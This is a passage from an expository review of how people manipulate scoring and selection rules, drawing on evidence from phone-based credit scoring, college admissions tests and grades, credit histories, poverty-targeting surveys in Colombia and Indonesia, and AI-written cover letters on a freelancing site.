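(The standard rule for income has a higher disclosed error here than in the previous table because the researchers re-estimated it after the experiment, which made its weights larger.)

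Dropping the half of the behaviours that were easier to change made the rules immune to gaming, since their errors were the same whether or not people saw the rules. For income, dropping these behaviours achieved 96% of the robust rule's improvement. For intelligence, it was slightly worse than keeping the standard rule, because the easy behaviours contained most of the little information available. With only the quarter of behaviours that were hardest to change, the rule was no better than paying everyone the same amount.

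The robust rule had the lowest disclosed error for both targets, which agrees with the theoretical argument for reducing the weight on an alterable feature instead of removing it. But its lead over the costliest-half rule was about 1 cent for income and less than 2 cents for intelligence. In this case, an organization that found the robust method too complicated would have lost very little by dropping features instead.

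It would still have needed to know which features to drop. In this comparison, the researchers chose them using costs that had taken months to measure. An analyst relying on judgement might keep, for example, the phone's average battery level, which was one of the best predictors but is easy to raise just by keeping the phone plugged in.

The researchers also simulated a decision-maker who kept refitting the standard rule. After about four rounds, the refitted rule's errors came close to those of the robust rule, then began to rise again. For intelligence, they eventually exceeded the original rule's error.

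### Asking people to predict the costs

A survey would be a much cheaper way to estimate manipulation costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to predict how a typical Kenyan smartphone owner would respond to various rewards. One question, for example, gave the number of texts a typical person sends in a week and asked how many they would send if each one earned 2 cents. The workers earned a bonus for each accurate prediction, and the best expert won $50.

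The survey costs had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. Respondents saw that texts are easier to change than calls with strangers but greatly underestimated the difference. In the experiment, the cost for calls with people outside a participant's contacts was 55 times the cost for texts sent, compared with about 1.5 times in the survey.

The way the researchers combined the answers probably explains some of this. They converted each answer to an implied cost and averaged the costs. A prediction of no response implies an infinite cost, so they treated it as a change of 0.001. One person who predicted no change therefore adds as much to the average as 10,000 people who predicted ten more texts, and the result depends mainly on how many respondents expected no response. A median might have better reflected what the respondents knew.

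Even these crude costs helped with one of the two targets, income. In simulations based on the experimental costs, a rule that used the survey costs had an error of $3.644 when disclosed, compared with $3.876 for the standard rule and $3.591 for the fully robust one. It therefore achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement over the standard rule, although it cut the weight on sent texts by only a third, compared with 80% for the robust rule. The survey costs brought no improvement for intelligence.

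The survey also had no question about how much responses would vary from person to person, apart from one about technology experts. The researchers used disagreement among the respondents as a substitute, but respondents may disagree about the average response even if everyone in Nairobi would respond identically. A survey like this may help a lender rank features by how easily people can change them, but it doesn't measure the variation that determines how far the weights should move.

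But an experiment doesn't have to follow the same people for months. Björkegren and colleagues repeated their analysis many times, each time using one randomly chosen challenge week per participant. The average of these estimates closely matched the original costs, though any single estimate was less reliable. A lender that sees each applicant only once could therefore measure costs by randomly varying the weights it announces across applicants, but it would need many applicants.

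## What admissions records show about tests and grades

In the opening example, applicants could raise a test score within weeks but could not change their grades. American admissions records mostly support this, but preparation courses raise scores less than their reputation suggests, and retaking the test raises them more. Applicants can do little about past grades, but schools can change what a grade means, and families can choose which classmates their child is ranked against.

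### What a preparation course adds

Students usually score higher after a preparation course, but many would have improved anyway, because they know the test better the second time and have had more schooling. Briggs, an education researcher, notes that studies without a comparison group report effects four to five times as large as those in studies with one.

Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching to Estimate the Effect*, compared 357 students who took a commercial SAT coaching course with 1,195 who didn't. All were in tenth grade in 2002 and had also taken the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. The coached students had scored 23 points higher on the PSAT's maths section and 16 higher on its verbal section. They came from better-off families, and 40% of them did more than ten hours of homework a week, compared with 25% of the others.

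After accounting for such differences, Domingue and Briggs estimated that coaching added 11 to 15 points in maths and 6 to 9 in verbal, on sections scored from 200 to 800. Only the maths gain was statistically significant. Coaching most helped students who came from well-off families or had taken demanding courses. The effects were similar to those found in earlier studies, even though the SAT had since dropped the kinds of question people thought easiest to coach.

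Matching can't rule out differences in motivation that the survey missed, but a randomized trial can. Sanchez and Cruce (2019) describe one in *No Pain, No Gain*, a study by ACT, which makes the other main entrance test. They took 5,106 students who had registered to retake the test and wanted free access to ACT's online course, and gave access to a random half for the last five or six weeks before the test. Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025), a review of research on test preparation, reports that the two groups' scores did not differ. More than half of the students given access never used the course, and the rest studied for an average of 2.1 hours.

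The trial therefore measured the effect of offering a course, which may be much smaller than the effect of completing one. It also suggests that raising a score takes more than money. The College Board, which owns the SAT, found something similar with its free course on Khan Academy. Students who practised for at least six hours scored 21 points higher than those who didn't use the course, but only 10% practised that much.

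Less is known about private tutoring, which can cost $175 to $364 an hour. Brookings found no rigorous study of its effect. *Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread?* followed 120,384 students from ninth to twelfth grade and found that score growth was related to family socioeconomic status, but better schools could explain that as easily as better tutors. The earlier models depend on how much more some applicants can gain than others, and the records provide the least evidence about tutored applicants, who may gain the most.

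### What a second attempt adds

Students who retake a test may be more determined than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2019), in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, avoid this problem by using students' preference for round numbers. A student who first scores 1290 is slightly more likely to retake the test than an otherwise almost identical student who scores 1300. Among 12 million students in the high school classes of 2006 to 2014, falling just short of a multiple of 100 raised the chance of retaking by 0.9 percentage points. Comparing the later results of students just below and just above these multiples shows how retaking affected those who did it because they had narrowly missed a round number.

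The SAT then had three sections and a maximum of 2400 points. On average, students' second totals were 46 points higher than their first. Most colleges, however, use a *superscore*, which combines a student's best result on each section across test dates. Superscores rose by 88 points after a second attempt and by 102 after all attempts. The 102-point gain is 34 points a section, compared with roughly 10 from a commercial course.

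A student can raise a superscore without learning anything, because each retake is another chance to be lucky. If luck moves each section score by a standard deviation of about 37 points, a second attempt that improves the average total by 46 points will raise the superscore by 88, as it did here. With the same amount of luck, a student who had learned nothing would still gain about 62 points, all of it through manipulation. These are this reference's own calculations, and they assume that luck follows a bell curve.

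The 46-point improvement in the total is harder to interpret, because it could come from learning or from familiarity with the test. Researchers could separate the two by comparing how well students did at college when they had reached the same final score after one attempt or after several. Goodman and colleagues could measure where students enrolled, but their data were too recent to measure degree completion precisely.

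Students in the lower half of the score range gained more from retaking the test. Their total scores rose by 91 points on the second attempt, compared with 22 for higher scorers. Some of this difference is probably luck, since a low first score is more likely to reflect a bad day. Retaking also raised the share of students who went to a four-year college by 13 percentage points overall and by 33 among lower scorers, but it had no effect on enrolment at colleges with the highest graduation rates. Goodman and colleagues caution that students who aim for a particular score may be unusually keen to attend college, so other students might benefit less.

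But the students who would gain most from retaking the SAT are less likely to do so. About 54% of test-takers retake it, and the rate is 21 percentage points lower for students from low-income families than for those from high-income families. The best predictor of retaking is how early a student first takes the test. More than 40% of Black, Hispanic and Native American test-takers first take it in twelfth grade, compared with just over 20% of white and Asian test-takers. Students who start that late have few test dates left before applications are due, so their scores are close to fixed.

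These figures give a rough idea of how far a college should discount the test. First scores have a standard deviation of about 300 points. If 54% of students retake the test and each gains 102 points, retaking accounts for about 3% of the variation in final scores. Even if the whole gain were manipulation and unrelated to natural scores, Frankel and Kartik's one-feature model would reduce the weight on the test by only about 5%, by this reference's calculation. The reduction should be larger if a college's applicants all have similar scores, or if expensive tutoring adds far more than the courses researchers have studied.

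Colleges can also change how they combine the attempts. Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, compare superscoring with a rule that counts only the best single sitting. In their model, a student who gets lucky in maths can keep that score under superscoring and put all further effort into the verbal section, but has to prepare for both again under the single-sitting rule. Students also prepare less for their first attempt when they know they can improve their score one section at a time, so superscoring can raise scores while reducing study. But superscoring also attracts some able students who can't prepare for both sections at once and who would otherwise not take the test.

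They then simulated 10,000 students, using College Board data from 2025 to set the model's parameters, and had a college admit the top 5%. Under superscoring, 95% of the richest fifth retook the test, compared with 47% of the poorest fifth. This 48-point gap is more than twice the gap in retake rates by income that Goodman and colleagues found in real records, although the two studies define the groups differently.

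| How the college treats several attempts | Qualified students from the poorest fifth whom it rejects |
|---|---|
| Superscore | 76% |
| Best single sitting | 76% |
| Weighted average of the better and worse sittings | 64% |
| Superscore minus the expected gain from luck | 52% |
| Superscore with a separate correction for each wealth group | 16% |

Switching from superscoring to the best single sitting made no difference to qualified students in the poorest fifth, because most of their disadvantage came from the assumption that preparation and retakes are harder for them to afford. The simulation included only about 25 such students, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance.

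### When the same grade means less

When teachers grade more generously, grades rise without students learning more. As more students reach the top mark, a college can no longer use grades to tell those students apart.

The San Diego campus of the University of California (UC) gives many new students a maths placement exam, so it can compare their school grades with a later measure of skill. UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.25 between the two. In 2024, more than a quarter of the students placed in a course covering maths from grades 1 to 8 had a perfect 4.0 average in high school maths. Among students whose skills were below middle school level, 42% had completed precalculus or calculus at school. Average maths grades rose slightly between 2020 and 2023 in almost every placement group, while more and more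 students needed remedial courses.

The correlation is low partly because nearly all the students the campus admitted had high grades, so their grades varied little. Grades would probably predict exam results better across all applicants. But the campus has to choose among applicants with high grades, and for them grades predict little.

UC San Diego attributes the problem partly to the pandemic, when many classes moved to pass-or-fail marks and teachers felt they had to lower their standards. A UC faculty task force had already found substantial grade inflation by 2020. The campus also found strong statistical evidence that grading standards differ between California high schools. Its admissions readers therefore compare each applicant with others from the same school. This corrects for generous grading at a school, but it makes an applicant's standing depend on their classmates.

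### Changing schools to improve class rank

A Texas law made it possible to test whether families would choose classmates with admissions in mind. Since 1998, the state has guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class a place at any public university in Texas, including the two most selective, UT Austin and Texas A&M. Legislators wanted to keep these universities open to students from poor and minority communities after a court ruling ended affirmative action there. But a student just outside the top tenth at a strong school could qualify by attending a weaker one, without learning anything more.

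In *Jockeying for Position*, Cullen, Long and Reback followed six cohorts of students from eighth to tenth grade, three before the law and three after. They used the first cohort to measure how hard it was to reach the top tenth of each high school and kept that measure fixed, so any later change in how competitive students' schools were had to come from where students enrolled. After the law, able students with an easier school nearby chose slightly less competitive schools than similar students had before, while able students without that option hardly changed their choices.

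Cullen and colleagues estimate that at least 5% of students with a motive and an opportunity to switch schools did so, or more than 140 students in each cohort. At their new schools, the score needed for the top tenth was 19 percentile points lower on average. Many attended the neighbourhood school instead of a competitive magnet school, which draws students from a wider area. About a fifth of the white students who switched pushed a Black or Hispanic student out of the top tenth, so the switching slightly undermined the law's purpose.

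In a 2011 version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues put the share at "as many as 25 percent". That figure is probably the number who switched divided by the number who would otherwise have applied to one of the two selective universities and been rejected. In the version with the 5% estimate, they warn against treating this ratio as a response rate, because families don't know in advance whether a university will reject their child.

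Even 5% is notable, because changing schools is a hard way to improve an application. The figure is a short-run estimate and leaves out families who moved before eighth grade. The incentive grew later, when automatic admissions at Austin passed 80% and left few places for anyone else. The state then capped them at 75% from 2010.

Many high schools make rank harder to change by requiring transfer students to attend for some time before they can count towards the top tenth. A student in the last two years of school then has little to gain from moving, but a thirteen-year-old can still choose which high school to attend. The law also had little effect on which schools send students to the two universities. Cortes found that over 18 years, the schools that had always sent students there continued to dominate.

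### California after the SAT

In 2020, UC's governing board went against the advice of the faculty task force and voted to stop considering SAT and ACT scores, starting with students entering in 2021. Supporters argued that the tests deterred qualified students from applying, and the number of applicants from California rose by 18% between 2020 and 2024.

At San Diego, the share of new students whose maths was below high school level rose from under 1% before 2021 to about 12% in 2025, when one in twelve were below middle school level. About 24% of students who start in the lowest maths course later fail, nearly fail or drop the first course in the easier calculus series, compared with about 10% of those who start in that series.

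It is tempting to conclude that the campus lost the information it needed and admitted the wrong students. UC San Diego's workgroup largely takes this view, and calls the lack of reliable information about maths since the SAT its "fundamental challenge". But its own figures point to several other causes:

- All UC campuses dropped the tests, but the others reported only a doubling or tripling of students unprepared for precalculus.
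- San Diego doubled its intake from high schools with many disadvantaged students in 2022. These schools accounted for 80% of that year's increase in remedial placements.
- Students had missed months of normal teaching. Maths scores on California's own school tests fell during the pandemic and have not fully recovered.
- The campus had used SAT scores to place some students directly into maths courses. Without them, more students probably had to take the placement exam, which would uncover weaknesses that had previously gone unnoticed.

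None of these explains the whole change. Among students from other high schools, the number in remedial maths rose from 85 in 2021 to 429 in 2025, so the new intake can't be the only cause. Looser course requirements can't be the only cause either, since the UC Academic Senate says UC's basic maths requirements have not changed in more than 16 years.

It is also unclear how much the weights changed. UC San Diego says it never used test scores "in a robust manner" in admissions, even when it required them. Its readers give each application an overall score without using fixed weights. The correlation between that score and the applicant's grade rank at their own school rose from 0.72 in 2020 to 0.79 in 2021 and 0.81 in 2024. Readers may have relied more on grades once they no longer had test scores. But the correlation could also have risen without any change in how readers judged applications,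 for instance if applicants with good grades became more likely to have the other qualities readers reward.

To separate the two, the campus would need to apply its old and new rules to the same applicants, which it can't do without test scores from the newer applicants.

### Why a college might choose to see less

Among students who took the SAT or ACT, those from the richest fifth of families were eight times as likely as those from the poorest fifth to score at least 1300 out of 1600 or the equivalent. The usual argument for dropping tests is that scores reflect such family advantages. Coaching probably explains little of the difference, since its measured effects are small. Brookings attributes much more of it to unequal schooling, which also produces gaps in grades and course-taking. A college that drops the test therefore still has to deal with unequal preparation, but with less information.

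Dessein and colleagues prove their general result in favour of seeing scores by showing that a college that requires everyone's score could copy any test-optional policy. It would ask applicants whether they would have submitted their scores voluntarily and ignore the scores of those who say no. Applicants would have the same choices and chances of admission as under the test-optional policy, so the college would do no worse. It may do better by using the extra scores where they help.

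The argument fails if requiring a test changes who applies. Dessein and colleagues consider the direct burden of taking the SAT small in normal times, since the test takes about three hours and costs about $60, with a waiver for poorer students. Some students may still refuse to apply anywhere that asks for scores. UC's rise in applications fits this explanation, but we can't know how many students would have applied if it had kept the tests.

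A college's inability to keep its promises is a weaker explanation. If applicants expected a college to assume that missing scores were low, those with good scores would submit them, then those with average scores, until only the lowest scorers withheld theirs. In 2022–23, however, 43% of students who used the Common Application, a form that many US colleges accept, did not submit scores. Many applicants evidently believed that colleges would not penalize them for this.

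Dessein and colleagues' own explanation is public pressure over admissions, as in the earlier example of the talented fencers. Suppose the public objects to any fencer with a score below 1300, and a college wants two fencers with scores of 1200 and 1440. If the scores are visible, the public objects to the fencer with 1200. If they are hidden, the public can judge only by the average of 1320 and objects to neither. If the average were 1280, hiding the scores would be worse for the college, because the public would object to both.

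Colleges may also have less admirable reasons for making tests optional. Under such a policy, mainly students with good scores submit them, which raises the average score that a college reports to rankings. Dessein and colleagues also suggest that some admissions officers read the rest of an application carefully only when they have no score to rely on.

Studies of how these policies affect diversity have had mixed results. Brookings cites one study that found a 3–4% increase in students with Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students, and a 10–12% increase in students from underrepresented racial groups. Another found no change. Both used data from before the pandemic, when fewer colleges had such policies, so the results may not hold now.

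### Restoring the test or replacing it

The share of Common Application colleges that required test scores fell from 55% in 2019–20 to 5% in 2021–22, mainly because the pandemic closed test centres. It was still about 5% in 2023–24. Most colleges remained test-optional in 2025, but some had restored their requirements, sometimes because they thought scores would help them recruit a more diverse class.

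Dartmouth College judges test scores in context, according to a 2024 report from the college that Dessein and colleagues quote. A 1400 counts for more if the applicant's school has low average scores and serves a lower-income community. This lets the college use the information in the test while allowing for unequal opportunities. Like the Texas law, though, it could give some families a reason to prefer a weaker school.

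In May 2026, UC faculty published an open letter calling for applicants to science and engineering majors to submit a maths score from the SAT or ACT, starting in 2027. More than 1,500 had signed it by mid-June, including seven of the nine chairs of UC maths departments, according to California Insider's *University of California Considers Reinstating SAT, ACT in Admissions Requirements*. The *Daily Bruin* (2026), UCLA's student newspaper, reported that month that the Academic Senate had proposed a comprehensive review of how to improve college readiness. It also described concerns that grades and essays are no longer reliable enough now that applicants can use artificial intelligence. Applicants could always change their essays, but these tools have reduced the work needed to write a good one.

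San Diego has tried to manage without the test. For 2025, it calculated a separate average for maths grades and used it to turn down some weaker applicants to majors that need calculus. Several hundred students lost offers, but the number of students who needed remedial maths did not fall.

The workgroup then proposed a "Math Index", a statistical estimate of each applicant's chance of needing remedial maths. It would use grades in particular courses, the number and type of maths courses taken, how recently the student took one, and the high school attended. Most of these are fixed by the time a student applies, but a student who knew the formula at fourteen could choose courses to suit it. Because the index would count against applicants from schools whose students place badly, it could encourage families to avoid those schools, the opposite of the incentive in Texas.

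The campus would refit the index every year, but only to students it had admitted, so it would not learn how rejected applicants would have done. To find out, the workgroup suggests admitting a small random sample of students without using the index. Existing policy allows such an experiment for up to 2% of admissions.

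## What credit, benefits and hiring show when a feature becomes easy to change

Few colleges publish their weights, so admissions records show what applicants changed more clearly than how colleges responded. Lenders, benefit offices and employers provide better evidence of how they responded. In each case below, people found a new way to change a feature or learned that it counted.

### Renting a credit history

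An American credit score depends partly on *utilization*, the share of a card's limit that the borrower is using, and partly on how long the borrower has had credit. A borrower can cut utilization within weeks but has to wait for a longer history.

In 2007, companies began to sell access to other people's credit histories. A cardholder can name an *authorized user*, who may use the card but doesn't have to pay the bill. The account's whole history then appears on that user's credit record, even if the user joined yesterday. For a fee, the companies found a cardholder with an old, well-run account who would add the customer as an authorized user without giving them the card or its number.

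Scoring companies couldn't simply screen these strangers out. Since the 1970s, federal rules have required lenders to consider accounts on which an applicant is a spouse's authorized user, but card companies generally don't report which authorized users are spouses. The rules were a response to banks often reporting couples' accounts in the husband's name alone, which left wives without a credit history.

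Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much a borrower could gain from an added account. They used 232,467 credit records from 2003 to build a scoring model that imitates commercial ones and gives each person's score as a percentile from 0 to 100. They then added the same 16-year-old card to every record, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments.

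With a rented account, the average score rose by 6.9 points. Borrowers whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the group lenders consider riskiest, moved up to the next category, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent delinquencies did. A rented account adds a good record without erasing missed payments, so those stayed nearly fixed.

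These gains were simulated with an unusually good account, and they don't show how many people bought one or how often the buyers defaulted. They also don't isolate the value of a long credit history, because the new card adds almost $15,000 of unused credit, which also lowers the borrower's overall utilization.

VantageScore responded by ignoring authorized-user accounts, while Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, revised its model to give them less weight. Avery and colleagues tested VantageScore's approach by refitting their own model without these accounts. One measure of accuracy, the largest gap at any score between the shares of good and bad borrowers who fall below it, dropped from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points.

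Dropping the accounts therefore reduces accuracy only slightly overall, which fits the theoretical case for removing a feature when others contain nearly the same information. The loss was larger for people with few accounts or short histories, about whom lenders know least. Among authorized users with no more than two accounts of their own, scores fell by an average of 5.2 points. Many of them were probably relatives of the cardholder, since the data predate the trade in histories. If a lender drops the feature to stop strangers from buying a history, a student on a parent's card also loses the history from that card.

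### Scores built on many months of balances

A lender can also make utilization harder to change by averaging it over a longer period. Suppose a borrower has owed $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit for two years, and pays the balance down to $500 just before applying for a loan. Utilization in the latest month falls from 80% to 10%, but the 24-month average falls only to 77%, because the borrower can't change the other 23 months. Clearing the card completely would lower the average by only 3.3 points.

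A borrower who learned of the rule two years in advance could keep the balance low for those two years. But someone who can do that probably is a better risk, so much of this response would be real improvement. The rule's disadvantage is that a borrower who has recently cut spending permanently must also wait two years to get full credit for it.

FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 both use this kind of record, known as trended data. Their formulas are private, but they use the direction of balances as well as their level, so a recent fall may count for more than it would in a simple average. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved both scores in 2022. In July 2025 it announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to the two companies. A borrower whose mortgage lender still uses the older FICO scores in 2026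 can gain as much as before by paying down a card in the month before applying.

### Colombia's poverty score

Governments in poorer countries often can't check incomes because many people work informally, so they estimate how poor a household is from its housing, possessions and family members. This method is called a *proxy-means test*. Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households and used their answers about utilities, housing, family members and education to score each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance.

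*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities. In the early years, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews around local elections. Sometime after July 1997, local officials learned the formula. The distribution of scores then showed a sharp break at the threshold of 47, with many more families at or just below it than just above. The opening college example predicted the same pile-up at the threshold.

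Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 collected similar information but had no effect on benefits, and scores calculated from them show no such break. It is therefore unlikely that the economy had left more families just under the line. Municipalities also had not started to interview more people in poor neighbourhoods.

Other patterns suggest that officials were more responsible for the cheating than families were. Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities where an unusually high share of families gave almost identical answers in the same month. Of the families with these answers, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated usually changed the answers and let the computer program calculate the score. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer and an extra vote mattered more. It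 seemed smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organizations, although these comparisons can't prove that closer scrutiny prevented cheating.

Whether a feature can be changed depends on who controls the record as well as who controls the underlying fact. People cannot undo their schooling, but in Colombia an interviewer or clerk could record fewer years of it than a person had completed.

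Moving weight from possessions to schooling makes sense if families can hide a washing machine but not a diploma. It achieves little if an official can change either answer just as easily. A stricter cut-off wouldn't help much either, since an official who knows the formula can aim for 46 as easily as for 47. Independent checks would make every answer harder to change. Families can cheat too, and Camacho and Conover cite evidence that individuals manipulated a second version of the census.

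### Asking about televisions in Indonesia

Hiding a possession is usually easier than giving it up. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, measured both responses in an experiment with the Indonesian government during its 2015 census of poor households, which covered 25 million households. They randomly divided the country's 34 provinces into two groups. In one group, interviewers asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and in the other they asked how many rooms it had. A second random division determined whether interviewers asked about mobile-phone SIM cards or a modern toilet.

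Households knew that the census would help decide who received benefits, but the government kept the formula secret. They had reason to expect the same questions next time, because 26 of the 29 questions about possessions in the 2011 census appeared again in 2015.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, reported ownership was 1.7 percentage points lower. Only 11% of households reported owning one, so reported ownership was about 15% lower in relative terms. The census questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect on reported ownership. A year later, the difference in reported televisions had disappeared.

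Shops' sales records show that people had hidden their televisions or failed to mention them. Sales would have had to fall by 61% for real ownership to fall by 15% in six months. Sales didn't fall, and Banerjee and colleagues could rule out a drop of more than about 4%. Phone companies' records showed no clear change in SIM cards, but 34 provinces were too few to reveal a modest one.

Households seem to have picked the answer that was both worth changing and easy to change. The researchers estimate that, if the formula had counted televisions, denying having one would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easy to hide under a cloth, whereas an interviewer who walks through the house can count the rooms.

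The government did not use the four new answers in its formula, so the experiment shows how people respond to a question they think might count, but not how the government would have reweighted the formula. The formula also covered 34 characteristics, which made it hard to guess what any single one was worth. A short published rule could have a much larger effect. For example, the charity GiveDirectly once chose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof, so a family that knew this would have had a clear reason to put off buying a metal one.

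### Cover letters after AI writing tools

Employers can change how much weight they give a feature more freely than a benefit office can, because they don't need a new formula. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. Until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, workers who wanted to tailor a letter to the job had to read the post and write the letter themselves. In April 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that produces a tailored letter in seconds.

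Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade applicants' cover letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each responded to the job post. Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half reading the post and writing the letter. Those who spent longer wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A tailored letter was therefore evidence that the worker would put effort into the job.

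Letters written with the site's AI button scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written letters, those that took workers less time scored higher, so a good letter no longer showed that its sender had made an effort.

A tailored cover letter used to distinguish workers, like education in Spence's model, because writing one took some of them more effort than others. When tailoring takes almost no effort, careful and careless workers can send equally tailored letters.

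Workers also used the button unevenly, which added noise because differences between letters now partly reflected who had pressed it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed 5.8 million applications for web-programming and marketing jobs on the same site between January and September 2023. About a quarter of the workers with access to the button used it for more than 90% of their applications, and almost half used it for fewer than 10%.

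### Did employers turn to past work?

Both studies also looked at reputation, which the site scores from a worker's past jobs and reviews. A worker can build a reputation over months but can't change it between seeing a job and applying, so it is a fixed feature for any one application. The table shows how the weight on each feature changed.

| | Coding jobs | Web and marketing jobs |
|---|---|---|
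| Period before | January 2021 to November 2022 | January to April 2023 |
| Period after | March to July 2024 | April to September 2023 |
| Employer's decision | Whom to hire | Whom to contact |
| Weight on a tailored letter | Fell from $25.67 to $14.85 (42%) | Fell by 52% |
| Weight on reputation | Rose from $27.96 to $46.24 (65%) | Rose by 22% |

Galdin and Silbert's dollar figures give the price cut that would raise a worker's chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in the feature. Cui and colleagues' percentages for web and marketing jobs compare how strongly each feature predicted that an employer would start a conversation with the applicant. Both are estimates from employers' real decisions.

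Employers therefore shifted weight from tailored letters to reputation, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weaker for final hiring decisions. In web and marketing jobs, the link between tailored letters and job offers disappeared, while the link between reputation and offers barely changed. Those employers gave reputation more weight only when deciding whom to contact. Employers of coders gave reputation more weight in hiring too, but the later data on those jobs come from more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when other things had also changed.

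Employers may still have given letters too much weight. In the later coding data, letters no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish with five stars, but employers still treated a better letter as worth $14.85. The five-star finding rests on only 1,659 hires, and a letter may reveal something that a star rating misses. Still, it is plausible that employers had not fully adjusted, because in web and marketing jobs the link between letters and contact weakened by about 51% among employers who had recently hired on the site and by 28% among the rest.

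### Other reasons the weights might have moved

AI tools reached the whole market at about the same time, so neither study has a comparison group of employers whose applicants couldn't use them. Both compare employers' decisions before and after the tools arrived, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the difference.

Cui and colleagues tested whether employers had only ever wanted a letter to be good enough. If so, and if AI lifted most letters over that bar, further tailoring would stop mattering even though employers' standards hadn't changed. They divided letters into ten groups by how closely they matched the job post. Before the button was introduced, an applicant's chances rose steadily from group to group, which doesn't fit a simple pass mark. Afterwards, the advantage over the least tailored letters was smaller in every group.

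Employers might also have disliked the style of AI writing without losing trust in letters generally. This probably explains some of the fall, since the link between tailoring and contact weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for the rest. A fall of 36% is still large, but some of those letters may have been written with ChatGPT, which the site's records can't show, so the fall for letters that people wrote themselves could be smaller.

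The timing supports the view that easier writing was the cause. In coding jobs, a letter that scored three points higher raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40% before ChatGPT. That advantage began to shrink after November 2022 and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its button. In web and marketing jobs, the drop came in the first month after the button appeared, while the number of new jobs stayed steady. GPT-4, a more capable model behind ChatGPT, had come out only a month before the button, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two tools. It doesn't much matter here which one was responsible, since both made letters easier to write.

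The rise in the weight on reputation is harder to explain. When one feature stops being informative, another should gain weight only if it carries some of the same information. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics they studied explain only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. Reputation was a poor substitute for the letter, so the theory gives little reason to expect its weight to rise by 65%.

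Crowding may account for much of the shift toward hiring people with good reputations. The average number of applications for a coding job rose from 29 to 63, and the site lists applicants largely in order of reputation. An employer who reads from the top and stops after a dozen will hire more people with good reputations even if they value reputation no more than before. Galdin and Silbert try to allow for this by counting only the applications an employer probably saw, but they have to infer which ones those were partly from the same ranking.

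Crowding is a less likely explanation in web and marketing jobs, where applications didn't rise much over the shorter period. But workers with access to the button already had better reputations, and access may have slightly raised their chances of hearing from an employer, so some of the 22% increase could come from the tool helping those workers. Both studies provide strong evidence that the letter came to carry less weight. The shift to past work is probably real but smaller than estimated.

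### What the hiring model predicts

The results in Galdin and Silbert that sound most widely applicable come from a simulation. They used data from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability and the lowest price the worker would accept for a job. They then calculated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from letters and had to judge applicants only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation.

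In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning price falls by 5%. More able workers lose out partly because they tend to need higher pay and employers now rely more on price. Employers end up about as well off as before, since the lower prices make up for the weaker workers they hire.

These figures describe a market in which letters have no value, but employers in 2024 still gave them more than half their former weight, so the real effect on who got hired was probably smaller. The model also holds everything else constant, although AI may have changed how well people code and which jobs employers need done.

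We can't tell from actual prices whether the model is right. The average winning bid for coding jobs fell from $113 to $108, about as much as the model predicts, but the average of all bids fell by a similar percentage. In web and marketing jobs, Cui and colleagues found no change in prices, the share of jobs filled or the share completed during the first five months. They didn't measure workers' ability, so employers could have hired weaker workers without any of these numbers changing.

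If employers relied more on past work, newcomers would be hurt most. In the later coding data, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the site. Newcomers could once make up for a missing record with a careful letter, and they can't build a record without being hired first. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers offer more short trial jobs and judge people by how they do the work. A trial is a bigger burden on the employer than reading a letter, but it would give newcomers something they can change that also shows how well they work.
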